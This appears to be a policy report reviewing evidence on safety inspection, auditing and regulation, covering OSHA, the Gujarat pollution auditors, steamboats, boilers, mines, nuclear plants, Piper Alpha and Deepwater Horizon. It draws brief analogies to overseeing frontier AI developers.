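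OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries with the same number of inspections by choosing the workplaces where inspections would help most. Choosing the workplaces likely to have the most injuries would have worked nearly as well. Either method would have been worth up to $850 million over the decade. OSHA did worse because it chose workplaces by their old injury rates, and a workplace that had a very bad year may no longer be especially dangerous. It still relies mainly on past rates (Claims Journal, 2025), although it now also selects some workplaces with suspiciously low rates and some that submitted no figures.

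Johnson and colleagues also tested whether the threat of an inspection is enough to reduce injuries. They looked at workplaces that were just above the cutoff for OSHA's inspection list but were never chosen for inspection because OSHA lacked staff. These workplaces had no fewer injuries than those just below the cutoff. But OSHA did not tell workplaces they were on the list until an inspector arrived unannounced, so managers may not have known that their risk of inspection had risen. The result is therefore weak evidence about how firms respond to a threat they can see.

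The fines were also too small to deter many employers. Li and Singleton estimate that an inspection near the cutoff increased penalties by about $6,200 on average. For a firm with a 1% chance of inspection each year, that adds only $62 to its expected annual fines, far less than most safety equipment costs. At the end of a visit, the inspector meets the managers to discuss any violations and weaknesses in their safety system, so inspections may have worked mainly by drawing managers' attention to hazards. If so, the results are better evidence that inspectors can find hidden hazards than that they can deter a firm from knowingly leaving a hazard in place.

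### Fines and press releases

Studies that separate inspections by outcome suggest that penalties matter. Tompa, Kalcevich and colleagues (2016), in *Policy Can Improve Occupational Health and Safety*, screened 11,947 references and kept 43 studies. According to the Institute for Work & Health's summary, the review found strong evidence that inspections with citations and penalties reduce injuries, and weaker evidence that inspections without penalties have no effect.

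This does not prove that the penalty makes the difference. Inspectors impose penalties where they find violations, and a workplace with violations has more to fix than one without. It is also more likely to have had an unusually bad year, after which injuries would have fallen anyway. To isolate the effect of a fine, researchers would have to find workplaces with the same violations and randomize which ones were fined. *Occupational safety and health enforcement tools for preventing occupational diseases and injuries*, a 2013 review for the Cochrane network, which assesses evidence in health research, was more doubtful than Tompa and colleagues. The review concluded that inspections reduce injuries in the long term but not the short term, called the effect of fines uncertain, and rated the evidence as low or very low in quality.

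Publicity may deter more firms than a fine does. In 2009 OSHA began sending local media and trade publications a press release whenever it fined a workplace at least $40,000, according to Safety+Health's *'Regulation by Shaming'*. In *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2020) compared the neighbours of workplaces fined slightly more than $40,000 with the neighbours of those fined slightly less.

The American Economic Association reports that workplaces within about three miles had 73% fewer violations and fewer injuries after a press release, even though OSHA had not inspected them in response. An ordinary inspection reduces violations at the inspected workplace by 48%. Johnson calculated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as a single press release did. That number depends on how many workplaces are close enough to be affected. Since 73% is about one and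 a half times 48%, the improvement at each nearby workplace equals that from about one and a half inspections, so 210 inspections implies about 138 workplaces.

Johnson's evidence suggests that employers improved to avoid costly reactions from their workers. He describes a weakness of his method in an appendix. OSHA records violations only at workplaces it inspects, so a press release that changes which workplaces are inspected can change the violation count without changing how safe workplaces are. Injuries also fell, which makes it less likely that this explains the whole result.

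Publicity multiplies the effect of inspectors but can't replace them, because someone has to find a violation before anyone can publicise it. The gain would probably be much smaller in an industry with only a handful of firms, such as frontier AI, because each developer has far fewer than 138 neighbours to influence. But those few firms are famous, so their customers and staff would be more likely to hear the news.

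### Who pays the auditor

A government that lacks inspectors can require firms to hire private auditors instead. The Indian state of Gujarat does this for plants with a high potential to pollute. Each plant used to choose an approved auditor, pay the fee and send the report to the state's pollution regulator, so an auditor who reported bad news risked losing the client.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested an alternative in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They worked with the regulator for two years on 473 plants, left about half under the old system, and made four changes for the rest:

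1. A lottery assigned an auditor to each plant, so the plant could not shop around for a lenient one.
2. A central pool paid every auditor the same fee, which was high enough to cover a proper audit.
3. Independent engineers returned to a random sample of the plants and repeated the auditor's measurements. These repeat visits are called back-checks.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

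The researchers also sent engineers to plants under the old system to measure how inaccurate the auditors' reports were. Auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the legal limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, when 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report that a plant complied when it did not.

Some firms audited plants under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so their false readings came from incentives rather than an inability to measure pollution. Plants under the new system cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from an honest report.

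Because the experiment made several changes together, it can't show how much each one contributed. Random assignment might achieve little without back-checks, since an auditor with a guaranteed fee could save effort by inventing the numbers. Back-checks also require something that a second person can measure again, and it is easier to re-measure a chimney's emissions than to re-check an AI developer's claim that its model won't evade its limits. Even so, the old Gujarat system resembles the FRONTIER Act's plan for private verifiers, and the experiment is a strong reason for someone other than the developer to choose and pay the verifiers.

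### When more inspections bring little gain

The same four researchers also tested whether the regulator needed more inspections. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) describes their experiment on 960 plants in Gujarat. They roughly doubled the inspection rate at half of the plants, assigning the extra visits at random, but compliance rose only slightly.

Deterrence theory predicts a better result only if each inspection is equally likely to lead to a penalty. Gujarat's regulator reserved its harshest measures, such as closing a plant, for extreme violators, and the extra inspections found fewer of these than the regulator's own inspections did. Most plants could exceed the limit by a moderate amount and expect few consequences, however often an inspector came.

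The regulator had been using its limited staff with some care. The researchers estimate that it inspected half the plants less than once a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest might get ten visits. They calculate that an inspection it chose for itself reduced pollution three times as much as one assigned at random. Rigid schedules therefore make inspections less effective, although they protect against favouritism and against an agency that stops inspecting. The regulator's information about pollution was still poor, and better monitoring would have allowed it to choose plants better.

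In a more recent trial, described in *Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries?* (2025), Greenstone, Pande, Ryan and Anant Sudarshan studied plants in the Gujarati city of Surat that had to install devices to measure their particulate emissions continuously. Some plants, chosen at random, joined a market in which they needed a permit for every unit they emitted. The others remained under the ordinary limits. Plants in the market held enough permits 99% of the time, while 66% of the others met the limits, and plants in the market emitted 20% to 30% less. Continuous measurement was evidently not enough by itself, since a third of the plants under the ordinary limits still broke them. The market put a price on each unit of pollution, so a plant gained from every reduction even if no inspector visited.

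### Rare disasters and systems that keep changing

These studies measure injuries and pollution, which are common enough to count, yet the federal lottery included about 16,000 listings of workplaces and still produced a disputed result. Catastrophes are much harder to study. Suppose a precaution cuts the yearly chance of disaster from 1% to 0.2%, as in the worked example of the autonomous system, and inspections get every firm to take it. To have an 80% chance of detecting this effect at the usual significance level, researchers would need about 1,460 firm-years with inspections and as many without. With 20 firms, half of them inspected, that would take 146 years, and researchers could expect 17 or 18 disasters in that time.

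Researchers could count near misses instead, but this would be useful only if fewer near misses meant fewer disasters. A workplace that prevents falls and cut fingers has not necessarily reduced its risk of an explosion. Using injury rates to choose which workplaces to inspect has a similar problem. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* points out that this method overlooks workplaces with dangerous conditions that "have not yet caused grave harm". A frontier developer that had never had a disaster would rank near the bottom of a list ordered this way.

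Factories also change slowly enough for old information to be useful. OSHA's inspections starting in April 2004 relied on injury data from 2002, and those it planned in 2025 relied on data from 2021 to 2023. A press that was missing its guard two years ago may well still be missing it, and a new guard can protect workers for years. But an AI developer may replace its model within months and change the tools or instructions around it every week. An inspector's findings could be out of date before the report is finished, and a fix that worked for one model may not work for the next.

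None of these experiments tested a safety committee or a duty to report incidents, and all of them took place where an inspectorate or pollution regulator already existed. They compare more inspection with less, or honest auditing with dishonest auditing. Researchers have to rely on historical cases to learn what happens when a dangerous industry gets its first inspectors, and in those cases inspections were not assigned at random.

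## What happened to accident rates after inspection began

Few historical cases show clearly whether inspection reduces accidents, but American steamboats are among the better ones. Congress passed two laws creating steamboat inspectors, and the second was much stronger.

### Steamboats

In April 1838 the steamboat *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed 151 people. Congress responded with the first federal safety regulation in any industry. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) calls its inspection system "rather toothless". Local federal judges appointed inspectors to inspect each boiler twice a year, but the law set no criteria for passing one. Owners paid $5 per inspection, which was the inspector's only income from the job. Many inspections were perfunctory or fraudulent, like the audits that Gujarat's factories paid for. The Act also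 treated an explosion as evidence of the owner's negligence, but few victims sued, partly because the typical owner was too poor to pay damages.

Congress tried again with an Act in 1852. The government now paid the inspectors, who could order changes at any time and who licensed engineers and pilots. Once a year they had to test each boiler by filling it with water and pumping it up to one and a half times its working pressure. The Act also required stamped iron plate of known quality and a safety valve in a locked case, so that the crew could not tamper with it. At the owners' urging, Congress dropped the rule that an explosion was evidence of negligence.

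Langlois and colleagues estimated explosions, deaths and traffic on the western rivers (the Mississippi and the rivers connected to it). Averaging their yearly rates gives these results.

| Period | Law in force | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1825–1838 | None for most of the period | 34 | 286 |
| 1839–1852 | Act of 1838 | 9 | 88 |
| 1853–1860 | Act of 1852 | 2 | 28 |

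Deaths fell by 69% after both the weak 1838 Act and the stronger 1852 Act. This doesn't show that the two were equally effective, because the rate had been falling since the 1820s as boilermakers and crews learned from experience. Langlois and colleagues therefore fitted a trend to the yearly rates, allowing for the age of the fleet and crowding on board, and looked for a sudden drop after each Act. They found none after 1838 and a large one after 1852. If the earlier trend had continued, the western rivers would have had about 131 explosions between 1853 and 1860, rather than the 47 that occurred. Traffic grew by 36% between 1852 and 1860, so the new rules evidently did not seriously harm the trade.

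Explosions per mile were 77% below the projected trend in 1853 but only 42% below it in 1860. This may be because the Act brought forward improvements that would have come later without it.

Some of those improvements were already under way. Older pumps ran off the main drive shaft, so they stopped feeding water to the boilers whenever the boat stopped at a dock, while the fires kept burning. Most explosions happened at or near docks. An independent pump, known as the "doctor", and glass water gauges both came into widespread use just before 1852. In 1849 the government also printed 10,000 copies of a report on why boilers explode, with long extracts from experiments it had funded in the 1830s. Langlois and colleagues suggest that this research may have saved more lives than the inspectors did. But the drop fits the date of the Act better than the dates around it. When Langlois and colleagues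 moved the supposed break to 1848 or 1850, the effect disappeared, and when they moved it to 1854 or 1856, it was weaker.

The counts are rough. The encyclopedia entry *Steamboat Act of 1852* gives more than 700 deaths from seven explosions in the eight months before the Act, while estimates by Langlois and colleagues imply about 238 deaths from 16 explosions in all of 1852, though only on the western rivers. The figures for 1860 agree better. Scientific American published an inspector's national count of 80 deaths by explosion and added 45 from a recent accident, for a total of 125, while the western-river estimate is about 111. The inspector also counted 308 deaths that year in collisions, which no boiler test would have prevented, and 300 of those deaths occurred in a single accident on Lake Michigan.

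### Boilers on land

Factories had no federal boiler inspectors, but some had inspectors from an insurer. Businessmen in Connecticut founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company in 1866 to combine insurance with inspection. HackerNoon's *The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company* (2023) reproduces the company's report for January 1871, when its inspectors examined 1,030 boilers and found 163 dangerous defects. In November 1889, according to the company's journal, *The Locomotive*, they visited 9,204 boilers, found 681 dangerous defects and judged 36 boilers unfit for further use.

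Dangerous defects fell from 16 per 100 boilers to 7. The insured boilers may have become safer because inspectors had the worst faults repaired on earlier visits. But the figures cover only two single months, the company's customers changed as it grew, and in 1889 its inspectors did not examine both the inside and outside of every boiler they visited. Comparing explosions among insured and uninsured boilers would be more useful, though it would still be biased if careful owners were more likely to buy insurance.

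National figures show no clear improvement in those years. Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere* reported in 1881 that the company had recorded 170 explosions in 1880, which killed 259 people and injured 555. Its list for 1889 had reached 161 explosions by the end of November. The true totals were probably higher, because the company could list only the explosions it heard about, and it learned of one fatal explosion in Dakota too late to put it in the right month. Without a count of boilers in use, nobody can calculate an accident rate from these numbers.

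On 20 March 1905 a boiler exploded at the Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killing 58 people. Inspectors had checked the inside of the boiler about a year earlier and the outside a month earlier, according to the New England Historical Society. The usual explanation is a hidden crack in a lap seam, a joint where one plate overlaps another. According to Farm Collector, such cracks grow slowly, ordinary tests miss them, and careful operation does not prevent them.

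A design rule could solve this problem, but more frequent visits would not have. Massachusetts adopted rules on boiler construction after the disaster, including pressure limits, and in 1914 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) produced the first edition of a national Boiler Code, according to ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam*. Volunteer committees of engineers write and revise the code. It now prohibits lap seams of this kind, so an inspector can reject a boiler that has one without having to find a crack.

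Deaths are now far rarer. ACHR News' *Boiler Accident Reports* gives 127 deaths from boilers and other pressure vessels over ten years in the 1990s and early 2000s, or fewer than 13 a year, compared with 259 from boilers alone in 1880, when the population was much smaller. The decline is probably due partly to the code and the inspectors, but also to better steel, welding and automatic controls, and to many factories replacing their own steam engines with electricity from a power station.

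Insurers still do much of the inspecting. Under the South Carolina law that the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors published in 2005, an insurer's "special inspectors" may inspect the boilers their company covers if they pass an examination or hold an equivalent certificate. The state does not pay them. Unlike Gujarat's auditors, an insurer that approves an unsafe boiler may have to pay for the damage if it explodes. Engineers write the safety standard, the state makes it law, and insurers inspect most of the boilers they cover.

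### Coal mines

Federal inspectors must visit every underground mine in the United States at least four times a year, a requirement Congress first imposed for coal mines in 1969. Explosions in underground coal mines killed an average of 477 people a year between 1906 and 1910, and fewer than three a year between 1991 and 1995, according to the CDC, the US public-health agency. The coal industry shrank in that time, but not nearly enough to explain the 150-fold drop in deaths.

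The CDC credits safer equipment and better ventilation for the decline in mining deaths in the first half of the twentieth century, so quarterly inspection can't explain most of it. The federal Bureau of Mines, founded in 1910, studied explosions for three decades before its staff had a right to enter a mine. As with steamboats, public research may have helped before public inspectors did. Mechanisation complicates the later figures. A machine that lets ten miners do the work of fifty leaves fewer people underground, so deaths can fall even if each hour of work is as dangerous as before.

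In *Data Mining Mining Data*, Kniesner and Leeth (2004) ran more than 200 versions of a statistical model of mine safety and deliberately chose the one that showed the largest benefit from the federal mine inspectorate. Even using that version, they judged that the inspectorate's enforcement was not cost-effective. In their view, miners would gain almost 700,000 years of life if the government moved a quarter of the enforcement budget to programmes such as heart-disease screening and defibrillators at worksites.

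This shows that the money might save more lives elsewhere, not that inspections save none. Every underground coal mine already had four inspections a year, so the data can indicate the effect of slightly more or less enforcement, but not what would happen without inspections. A government deciding whether to create an industry's first inspectorate needs to know how having inspections compares with having none.

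*Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining* (Gowrisankaran, He and colleagues, 2015) compares mines in a state that has just had a disaster with mines elsewhere. Gradual mechanisation should affect both groups, so it is unlikely to explain a sudden difference between them. In the second year after a disaster, accident rates at mines in the same state fell by 18% to 80%, depending on the type of accident and the estimate, and productivity fell by 11%. An earlier version of the paper found that inspections and penalties increased after a death, and that less severe accidents then fell by 10%.

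These estimates are too wide and unstable to support a precise claim. They also don't isolate the effect of inspection, because a nearby disaster also frightens managers and miners. Gowrisankaran and colleagues found some evidence that mines employed more managers after a nearby disaster. The results suggest that mines could have been safer all along with somewhat lower output, and that owners accepted this reduction only after a disaster nearby.

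### Reactors under the same inspectors

American nuclear plants have had too few serious accidents to calculate a meaningful death rate, so researchers use warning signs such as emergency shutdowns, fires and workers' radiation exposure. Emergency shutdowns became much rarer in the decades after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. In those years the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stationed resident inspectors at the plants, the utilities set up their own inspection institute, and operators gained experience running their reactors. The national trend can't show which of these mattered most.

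*Uranium Triangle* (2022) compares nuclear reactors and finds that those whose operating licences took longer to review later had fewer reportable safety events. The relationship holds after many statistical controls. If reviewers spent longest on the plants that worried them most, the true benefit could be larger than this comparison suggests. But longer reviews might also reflect other differences between plants or their owners that the controls miss, and a plant can have fewer reported events because it reports fewer of those that occur.

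A change of ownership provides a better test of whether profit undermines safety. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, utilities sold about half of America's commercial reactors to companies that competed to sell electricity. The utilities had charged regulated prices that covered their costs. The new owners kept whatever they saved, so critics feared they would skimp on safety. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compares the change in safety at the sold reactors with the change at those the utilities kept. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes any trend the two groups shared, including the effect of a change in the NRC's rules for all plants.

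Safety did not get worse at the sold reactors, and it seemed to improve on several measures. They had fewer unplanned events and fires, faced fewer serious enforcement actions and exposed workers to less radiation, although the estimates were imprecise. They also produced much more electricity. Hausman suggests that the new owners took more care because a plant in a competitive market loses a lot of money whenever it stands idle.

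It is less certain that deregulation improved nuclear safety than that it did no harm. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they saw as errors in the data and method, and found much smaller effects on emergency shutdowns. When they left out 2008 and 2009, or looked only at the years before 2008, the effect was no longer statistically significant. Hausman (2019) replied to their criticisms in *Comment*. Neither side's results indicate that profit-seeking owners ran less safe plants.

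Those owners still had the same inspectors, and Hausman's explanation depends on them, because an unsafe plant loses money when the NRC shuts it down. She warns that the result might not hold under weaker regulation, or at a plant close to retirement, whose owner has little future profit to protect. Her evidence therefore supports giving inspectors the power to stop a profitable activity rather than leaving safety to the market.

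### The price of nuclear regulation

Critics also say that inspection and safety rules cost too much in nuclear power. *Nuclear Power* (2026), from the free-market institute AIER, proposes letting market conditions determine insurance and safety "in place of federal rulebooks". The American Action Forum, a campaigning think tank, puts the regulatory burden on an average plant at $60 million a year, and says this exceeded the profit margin at six or more plants. Lochbaum (2014), in *Price-Anderson and Nuclear Safety Good Buys (or Good Byes?)*, recalls that the owner of one Pennsylvania plant spent about $100 million on a single upgrade, a fifth emergency generator.

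The larger complaint is that regulation may have prevented reactors from being built. Coal kills far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power does, mainly through air pollution. If regulation made reactors too expensive and utilities burned coal instead, the resulting deaths would not appear in any record of nuclear accidents. Regulators of driverless vehicles face a similar risk if they delay cars that are safer than human drivers. This argument has had political success, including a 2025 presidential order to speed up reactor licensing.

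In *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) studied 107 American plants and found that construction costs more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled. Indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, accounted for 72% of the increase between 1976 and 1987. Not all of these costs come from regulation, since a supervisor may be checking compliance with a safety rule or sorting out a late delivery. IFP, a think tank that wants cheaper nuclear power, cites the 72% figure in its case against growing regulation, but the figure does not show how much of the increase regulation caused.

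Eash-Gates and colleagues studied why the containment building, the steel and concrete shell around a reactor, more than doubled in cost between 1976 and 2017. They attributed about 30% of the increase to safety staff and inspectors interrupting the work, about 40% to declining performance on site for other reasons, and the remaining 30% to changes in design and engineering practice. Interviews with workers support the second cause: in one set, skilled workers reported being unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, mostly because of poor management, missing tools and crews getting in each other's way.

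The 30% is an unreliable estimate of regulation's full share. It may be too low, because the researchers counted the extra paperwork that the NRC demanded after Three Mile Island partly as a change in engineering practice. Designers also chose a thicker steel shell partly for safety, and constant rule changes may have contributed to poor morale. On the other hand, the direct cost of the containment building was only 3% to 4% of a plant's total in 1976 and 1987, and the building's strict safety requirements could subject it to unusually heavy inspection.

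Even the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank generally hostile to regulation, says it is difficult to separate the effect of nuclear safety rules from that of bad management, and that nobody knows whether the rules were worth the cost. It notes that some of the rules followed real accidents, such as a 1975 fire in a cable room at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama. The worst delays came when new rules forced builders to redo finished work. This is a reason to settle the rules before construction begins, which a regulator could do without weakening them.

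It is also unclear whether looser rules would have produced many more reactors. The Three Mile Island accident began a long halt in construction, and an earlier accident might have had the same effect. Costs have also risen in other countries, including some that build quickly. The claim that regulation kept out a safer source of energy is partly plausible, but studies of construction costs cannot show how many reactors it prevented.

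### What a before-and-after series can establish

Governments tend to pass safety laws after disasters, which distorts any comparison that starts with the disaster. On the western rivers, the death rate from steamboat explosions in 1838 was twice that of 1837, so it would probably have fallen the following year whatever Congress did. To show what rate was normal, a series must cover many years before the law, as the steamboat series does.

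Measuring the effect of inspection also requires a comparison group. The inspection rules of 1838 continued to apply to boats without passengers for many years after 1852, so comparing the two kinds of boat would be a stronger test than comparing passenger boats with their own past. South Carolina, the last state without a boiler law, could have served as a comparison for boilers on land. But without a law, nobody had to report accidents, and the National Board found a lack of statistics when it looked for them in 2003.

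Explosions on the western rivers fell from 16 in 1852 to 5 in 1853, while traffic grew by 13%. Slow progress in engineering is a poor explanation for so sudden a drop, so the Act of 1852 probably saved lives. We can't tell from the yearly totals whether the pressure test, the licences or the locked valves were responsible, but the failure of the 1838 Act suggests that sending inspectors without a standard or independent pay achieves very little.

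A good record on ordinary accidents may be almost no help in predicting the worst ones. In the eight years after 1852, explosions on the western rivers killed about 580 people. In April 1865, with the inspection law still in force, the *Sultana* exploded near Memphis while carrying more than six times as many passengers as it should have. *Steam boiler safety and the deadliest maritime disaster in U.S. history* (Budimir, 2025) gives estimates of between 1,500 and more than 1,800 dead.

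## What accident inquiries found about the overseers

Accident rates can be evidence that inspection works, but they rarely show how it fails. Governments usually learn how inspection fails after a disaster, when investigators read the regulator's files and question its staff. Five such inquiries, into two nuclear accidents, two offshore oil disasters and the crashes of one airliner model, examined the regulator about as closely as the company. In all five cases, an agency with legal powers was already overseeing the company, and its officials had some warning of what later went wrong.

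### A regulator absorbed in licensing

On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at the second reactor of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water drained away. The operators did not realise this for more than two hours, and they cut back the emergency pumps because their instruments suggested that the system was too full. About half the fuel melted, although little radioactive material escaped. President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, a mathematician and university president, to investigate the accident.

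The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) so preoccupied with licensing plants that it neglected overall safety. Congress had created the NRC in 1974 by splitting up an agency that both promoted and regulated nuclear power, but the old agency's priorities persisted. One of the NRC's own commissioners thought it was still "fundamentally geared to trying to nurture a growing industry".

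The licensing process had large gaps. A utility had to analyse accidents in which one component failed, but not those in which two failed independently. The NRC concentrated on parts labelled "safety-related", and the utility proposed the labels. The relief valve had no such label because a second valve behind it could close the pipe, and the second valve had none because the relief valve was in front of it. As a result, neither valve had to meet the NRC's design criteria, and inspectors did not ordinarily check them.

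When a problem affected several plants, the NRC called it "generic" and could then license each plant without solving it. In 1976 its advisory committee asked for more study of unlikely accidents before the Three Mile Island reactor entered service. NRC staff labelled the request generic and licensed the reactor two years later with the question still open.

The clearest warning came from the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where operators had also shut off the emergency pumps during an incident in September 1977. The NRC's published account listed the event under "valve malfunction" and left out what the operators did. In 1978 an NRC inspector spent about five months trying to interest his colleagues in the operators' mistake. He finally went to two commissioners, who took him seriously, but they met only a week before the accident.

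Inspections were also weak. Shortly before the Three Mile Island accident, the principal inspector for the reactor completed an inspection by reading the utility's records and interviewing its staff, without examining any equipment. *Three Mile Island* (1980), by Congress's auditors at the GAO, compared eight investigations of the accident and concluded that the NRC had known about many of the deficiencies for some time.

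Kemeny's commission wanted a single administrator to replace the NRC's five commissioners. Carter and Congress kept the five and gave the chairman more power. Devanney, in *TMI Lessons*, doubts that either change would have mattered, because reorganising an agency doesn't change its incentives. He complains instead that the NRC has no reason to care whether electricity is cheap.

### Resident inspectors and INPO

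The NRC had begun stationing inspectors at a few plants before the accident, and afterwards it placed them at every plant. Each site usually has at least two of these resident inspectors working full-time. They walk through the control room, watch tests and repairs, and read the plant's internal fault reports. The NRC limits how many years they can spend at one plant so that they don't grow too close to the people they inspect.

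Stationing inspectors at a plant helps a regulator see problems, but the inspectors can still miss them and the regulator's managers can delay action. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that leaking acid had eaten a football-sized hole through the reactor's thick steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the pressure. The corrosion had gone on for years while NRC inspectors were stationed at the plant. NRC staff had wanted the reactor shut down by the end of 2001 to check for cracks, but the agency let it run until February. The NRC's inspector general later attributed the delay largely to a wish to spare the owner expense.

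Kemeny's commission also told the industry to police itself. In December 1979 the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends a team to each plant about every two years for a peer review. The team, made up of INPO staff and experienced people on loan from other utilities, watches operators and maintenance crews and compares their work with the best practice in the industry rather than the legal minimum. The people on loan also take ideas back to their own utilities.

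The team reports privately to the utility's chief executive, and INPO gives the plant a grade from 1, the best, to 5. Chief executives hear about one another's results at a closed annual meeting, where a poor grade is embarrassing. A poor grade also costs the utility money each year, even if the plant has no accident, because its insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums. The utilities jointly own this insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which covers damage to their plants and the cost of long shutdowns, and requires its members to belong to INPO.

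INPO does not publish its grades or its reports on individual plants. Its defenders argue that staff would stop speaking frankly if their words could appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit. Critics reply that people living near a poorly graded plant are most at risk but cannot find out its grade. A campaign group linked to Ralph Nader's Public Citizen sued for INPO reports held by the NRC. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could withhold them because INPO had supplied them voluntarily and in confidence. Independent researchers also cannot test whether low grades predict trouble, because the grades are secret. INPO's teams, like the NRC's inspectors, missed the corrosion at Davis-Besse.

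### Piper Alpha

On 6 July 1988 an explosion and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform run by the American company Occidental, and killed 167 people. The night shift had started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance. The government asked Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, to investigate.

According to Energy Voice, a trade news site, Britain's Department of Energy oversaw both oil production and offshore safety, which some people saw as a conflict of interest. In 1980 a government committee advised keeping this arrangement, though its two trade-union members dissented. In The Independent's *Five years later they are still in peril on the sea*, a Glasgow professor says the oil companies had run the industry "virtually on their own terms".

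The department inspected Piper Alpha regularly. The energy secretary told Parliament that its inspectors had found deficiencies and that Occidental had already been convicted over some of them (Hansard, 1990). But Cullen called the inspections "superficial to the point of being little use as a test of safety". According to the Oil & Gas Journal (1990), he found that they had missed obvious faults, and he blamed understaffing and poor guidance. He also questioned whether inspections of this kind could ever measure how well a company manages safety, a criticism that hiring more inspectors to make the same visits would not have addressed.

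Occidental's managers had also never systematically identified what could go wrong. In a 2018 speech reported by Energy Voice, Cullen recalled that they had rejected undersea shut-off valves and fireproofing as impractical.

The government accepted all 106 of Cullen's recommendations. It first made the energy department's safety staff a separate division under Tony Barrell, an engineer from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace-safety regulator. It then moved the division to the HSE, which had no stake in oil production. During the transfer, a minister told Parliament that he "utterly" rejected a claim that ministers had failed to support the old inspectors (Hansard, 1991).

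### How a safety case works

Cullen's main proposal was to make the operator prove that its platform was safe. The rules took effect in May 1993, according to the HSE. A safety case goes through seven steps:

1. The operator describes the installation, the people on it and the work they will do.
2. The operator identifies everything that could cause a major accident, such as a gas leak or a collision with a ship.
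3. Engineers estimate how likely each accident is and how many people it could kill.
4. The operator shows that its precautions make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable". Under British law, it must add a precaution unless the cost would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit.
5. The operator explains how managers and contractors will keep the precautions working, and who will independently check the critical equipment.
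6. The HSE accepts or rejects the case. The platform cannot operate without an accepted one.
7. Inspectors compare the platform with the operator's promises. The operator revises the case after any major change and reviews it at least every five years.

Much depends on the numbers in the third step. Suppose a platform each year has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fire that would kill 20 people, and a £1 million fire wall would halve that chance. Over 20 years, the wall would save 0.2 lives on average. At £2 million per life, the benefit is £400,000. The wall costs two and a half times as much, which an inspector might not consider grossly disproportionate. If the operator's engineers put the yearly chance of a fire at 1 in 10,000, the benefit drops to £40,000, and the operator can argue against building the wall.

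Supporters like safety cases because the operator has to look for its own hazards, including those no rulebook covers. A checklist written for old platforms may be useless on a new design. But Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to collect evidence that it is. She wanted them to try to show that it is dangerous instead. She also found little hard evidence that safety cases reduce accidents. The law professor Rena Steinzor warned the same year that safety cases would work badly in the United States, because its offshore regulator lacked the staff to challenge an oil company's analysis.

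In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Contractors had recently helped to prepare a safety case for the Nimrod fleet, but it missed the hazard that probably caused the fire. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that the contractors and the Ministry of Defence had treated the safety case as paperwork because they assumed that an aircraft with a long record must be safe.

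Safety cases may well have reduced the risk of another offshore disaster as deadly as Piper Alpha, but the fact that Britain has not had one since 1988 is not enough to confirm it. Production in British waters began in 1967, so Piper Alpha was the only disaster of its size in about 21 years. If disasters had remained that frequent, there would still have been about a 16% chance of no repeat in the 38 years to 2026.

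An AI developer would find the third step especially hard. Offshore engineers can draw on failure rates for thousands of similar valves and pumps, but nobody has comparable figures for a new AI model.

### Deepwater Horizon

In April 2010 a BP oil well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, killing eleven workers and releasing more than four million barrels of oil. The overseer, the Interior Department's Minerals Management Service (MMS), leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the government's revenue, approved drilling plans and enforced the safety rules. President Obama's inquiry, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, concluded that political demand for revenue and industry demand for faster permits had often taken priority over safety. Safety+Health's *Blame to go around* quotes the commissioners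 as writing that the agency had "a built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling" from its creation.

The agency also had too little money and expertise. Its budget for leasing and regulation stayed flat or shrank over two decades in which deepwater production boomed. The Denver Post's *Tracking down Minerals Management Service's dysfunctional history of drilling oversight* (2010) reports that about six years earlier a consultant had warned that the device meant to seal a well in a blowout might not work in deep water, and that the agency required no changes. It also found that the agency had accepted a BP spill plan listing walruses among the Gulf's marine mammals.

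Under several administrations, MMS staff had proposed requiring each company to manage its risks under a documented safety system, but industry opposition delayed the rule until September 2010, five months after the blowout. Companies also defeated the agency's plan for wider incident reporting, with help from the White House budget office, which agreed that it would cost too much. As a result, no law required companies to report near misses. The United States had the highest reported death rate in offshore drilling among comparable countries and the lowest reported injury rate, which suggests that many injuries went unreported.

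The companies made most of the dangerous decisions themselves. The commission listed nine decisions that had increased the risk at the well, and at least seven of them saved time. The MMS had approved one of the nine, a plan to set a cement plug 3,000 feet below the seabed.

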